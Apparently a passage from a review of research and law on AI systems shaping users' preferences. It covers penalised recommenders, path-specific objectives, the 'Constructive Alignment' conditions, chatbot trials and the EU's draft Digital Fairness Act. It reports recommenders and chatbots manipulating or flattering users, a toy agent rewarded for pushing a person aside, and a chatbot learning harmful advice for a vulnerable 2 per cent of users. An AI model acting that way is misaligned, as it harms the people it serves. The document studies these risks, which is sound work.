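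| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the long-term recommender left users much closer to both baselines. Its engagement (the score by current preferences) fell by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree. The penalised recommenders' higher total is less impressive because they were trained to raise it.

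These figures come from training and scoring the recommenders with full access to the simulated users. A real company would have only a learned model of its users. When the researchers relied on such a model, the penalised long-term recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, so a company would have picked the better system. But the unpenalised one's estimated total was 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36.

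The first step, inferring hidden preferences from behaviour, is the weakest because the designers must assume how preferences produce choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose what they value more, according to a standard formula. Their method still worked when this assumption was somewhat wrong, and they suggest that designers could detect a bad assumption because it would predict users' choices poorly. But a model could predict choices perfectly and still be wrong about what someone wants, since a party guest who loves crisps and one who can't stop eating them may make exactly the same choices.

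The random recommender is also a questionable baseline. Carroll and colleagues would rather know how preferences would develop if people could consider everything available, but nobody has such data. A random feed might never show a listener enough opera for her to learn to like it, and the method would then penalise a recommender that did. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes in preferences, because nobody can list all the harmless ones.

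### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an AI system's incentive to influence a person's preferences. They score each action as if it had no effect on those preferences, by counting only the causal paths from the action to the reward that don't pass through them.

One example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary system pushes him in and collects 10 points. A system with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if he will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing him gains nothing and it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, however, it takes the short way.

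The same rule would protect natural Bob from conversion, because the system would score any conspiracy content it showed him as if he still hated it. But if a friend turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the system goes by his new preferences and shows him the content. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, even though the system gets no credit for keeping him that way.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their approach in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They compared three ways of estimating the preferences users would otherwise have had: simulating a random recommender, applying a simple rule for how interests grow, and holding the original preferences fixed. All three slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15 per cent to the training time. But interests still changed, and even a random recommender changed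 them somewhat, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and don't know how to prove that it holds. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also point out that if the content a user finds most interesting today happens to radicalise her, a system that serves her present interests will radicalise her even if it has no incentive to.

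The score is also hard to calculate for real people. Watching a video might change a woman's tastes and make her more loyal to the site. If loyalty counts toward the score and changed tastes don't, the designers have to separate two effects of the same event. Experiments alone can't separate them over several steps, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which effects to exclude, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical decision.

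### Five conditions on how a person changes

A company could also let its system influence people within limits. *Constructive Alignment* sets five conditions that a system would have to meet while trying to improve a person's wellbeing:

| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values below a set level |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her with little regret, judged by the preferences she has at the end |
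| Bounded influence | Keep the size and speed of any departure from a baseline within set limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs that her preferences depend on |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants |

Factual error is the easiest of these to measure today. Researchers can test what people know before and after they use a system, and can score people's forecasts against what happens. They can also measure bounded influence for groups if a company randomly assigns users to different versions. However, the proposed formula compares average preferences. If a feed moved half its users ten points left and half ten points right, the average would stay the same, so researchers would have to compare the whole spread of answers to detect the influence.

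Surveys can measure coherence and regret, but a provider could improve both scores by changing the person more thoroughly. For example, the Alice whose assistant soothed her worries has no regrets and no conflict between her diet and her values. Checking her factual beliefs would reveal the assistant's influence only if it had misled her about the risks. Empowerment is the furthest from a usable test, because the paper gives no formula for a person's freedom to develop new preferences.

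The paper also leaves open what the baseline should be and where to set the limits. For a tutoring system, it suggests comparing its pupils with those taught by a human tutor instead of with pupils left alone. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

### Testing a system on its users

A good test of a deployed system needs a comparison group, the same questions about preferences before and after, and a later question about whether people endorse the change. Companies already assign users at random when they compare versions of a product, so they could add these questions to those tests.

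*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses the month-long ChatGPT trial that Fang and others ran with OpenAI. Before and after the trial, the 981 participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25 to 32 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82 to 77 per cent.

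Those averages could reflect anything that happened that month, but the trial also randomly assigned people to different topics. The share choosing AI rose by 12 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT and fell by 1 point among those who discussed impersonal matters. The difference of about 13 points is better evidence of a preference shift than either change alone.

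It isn't conclusive, because the groups differed from the start. In the personal group, 32 per cent already chose AI, compared with 20 per cent in the impersonal group, a surprisingly large gap between randomly assigned groups. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and uneven losses may explain the gap. Shi and colleagues adjust for people's initial answers, but this can't correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

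Their shorter experiments avoid some of these problems. People said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, and then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human. But people came to think that AI gave better emotional support than they had expected, so some of them may have discovered something they liked. The experiments also can't show whether the preference lasted, because people were asked straight after the conversation.

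Asking people again later could help with both points. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and let them edit their old answers. 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. The figure may overstate stability, since it is easy to agree with your own words. A company could still use this approach after a preference has changed, by showing someone her answers from before and after she used a chatbot and asking which she stands by.

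The soothed Alice would stand by her later preference. To guard against this, researchers could also ask people at the start which changes they would welcome, and ask the final question after people have gone a few weeks without the system. Suppose 40 users say beforehand that they would object to preferring a chatbot to their friends, and all 40 later come to prefer it. If only ten of them still object, the company should not count the other 30 as simply satisfied.

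The form of the questions matters too. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written instructions, and often misjudged which method was more accurate. As few as two choices predicted as well as a written prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that estimates of one person's preferences from a short history were hard to reproduce. A test should therefore use both statements and choices, and draw conclusions about groups rather than individuals. Asking about preferences can also change them, so the comparison group should get the same questions, and some users should get them only at the end.

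### What companies earn from shaping wants

A company has less reason to run such tests if it profits from the changes they would reveal. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for clicks to optimising for watch time. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations for the change. One is that watch time favoured videos that people finished over those with misleading titles, and the other is that it created more opportunities to show advertisements. Both may be true, so the change could help users and still give the company a reason to keep them watching longer than they would like.

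A flat subscription weakens that reason, because an extra hour of use brings in no extra money and each chatbot reply costs money to produce. But the company still gains if the customer feels unable to leave. A customer who pays $20 a month and stays for ten months brings in $200. If she becomes attached to the chatbot and stays for 15 months, she brings in $300, even if she uses it less. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, people's attachment to the model became a reason to subscribe.

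Easy switching between AI systems helps people who notice an influence and dislike it. Letting them take their stored preferences to a rival would make switching easier, although an old profile might carry the influence with it. Competition does little for people who like how a product has changed them. In experiments by Cheng and others, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and said they were more likely to return. A company that made its chatbot more candid could lose those customers to a competitor that didn't.

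People could instead use an independent agent to filter what a provider shows them. Ad blockers did this for web pages, and Gamba and colleagues describe how the interests behind them changed. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charging larger advertisers for inclusion. The makers of a rival blocker, uBlock Origin, rejected this arrangement and left the choice to users. A company that provides an AI agent to screen feeds could also be tempted to take money from the companies whose content it screens.

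Such an agent also needs access to other companies' services. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. According to Gamba and colleagues, platform providers make up the foundation's governing board, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. The standard is new enough that it could still be changed.

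### What the law covers

The EU's most direct attempt to limit these effects was still only a proposal in December 2026. The European Commission published its draft Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), the draft would let adults switch off four kinds of feature:

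- autoplay and other content that runs on without regular breaks
- notifications unconnected with the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service more often or at set times
- features that simulate personal relationships

Minors should not have access to these features at all. This restriction could directly affect companion chatbots. China has had rules on human-like AI services since July 2026, and some US states have laws on companion chatbots.

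An authority could enforce the switch-off rule without proving that a feature had affected anyone. As National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains, a breach would be unfair in itself, whether or not the feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. The authority would therefore not have to measure preferences, but the rule covers only the listed features. It would not cover a chatbot's flattery unless a court decided that flattery simulates a relationship.

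The draft's general test does cover effects. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is generally unfair if it falls short of professional standards and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. But an average can hide harm to a small group. Williams and others' chatbot learned to give harmful advice to 2 per cent of its simulated users and sound advice to the rest. The draft partly allows for this. If a practice mainly affects vulnerable people and the company could have foreseen the vulnerability, authorities would judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

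This test covers distorted economic behaviour, not changed preferences. A man who slowly comes to prefer a chatbot's company to that of his friends may never buy anything he would otherwise have refused. The proposed rules on AI agents have a similar focus. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that a business whose agent makes contracts for a consumer would have to ask her at first use whether she wants to approve all of them or only some, such as those above a certain price. An assistant that books jazz concerts every week would then need her permission for whichever bookings she had asked to approve. Its bookings could still shape her taste, even if she approved every one.

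Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch for addictive features is too weak. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that a switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants these features to stay off until the user agrees to them. The default matters more if a feature changes what people want, because someone who has spent a month with a simulated companion may no longer want to switch it off.

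EU law already covers some of these designs. According to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, the Commission reached a preliminary view in July 2026 that Facebook and Instagram may be breaking the Digital Services Act with feeds that never end, videos that start by themselves, notifications and recommendations tailored to each user. The Digital Services Act would take precedence over the new act if the two conflicted, as would the AI Act, which has its own ban on manipulative techniques.

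A law against changing preferences as such would need evidence of what people would have wanted without that influence. Dai and Koh's proposed limits on targeted advertising depend on the same evidence. Randomised tests could provide it for groups of users, but the provider controls the product and holds the data. A regulator would therefore probably have to require the tests and have someone other than the provider check them.
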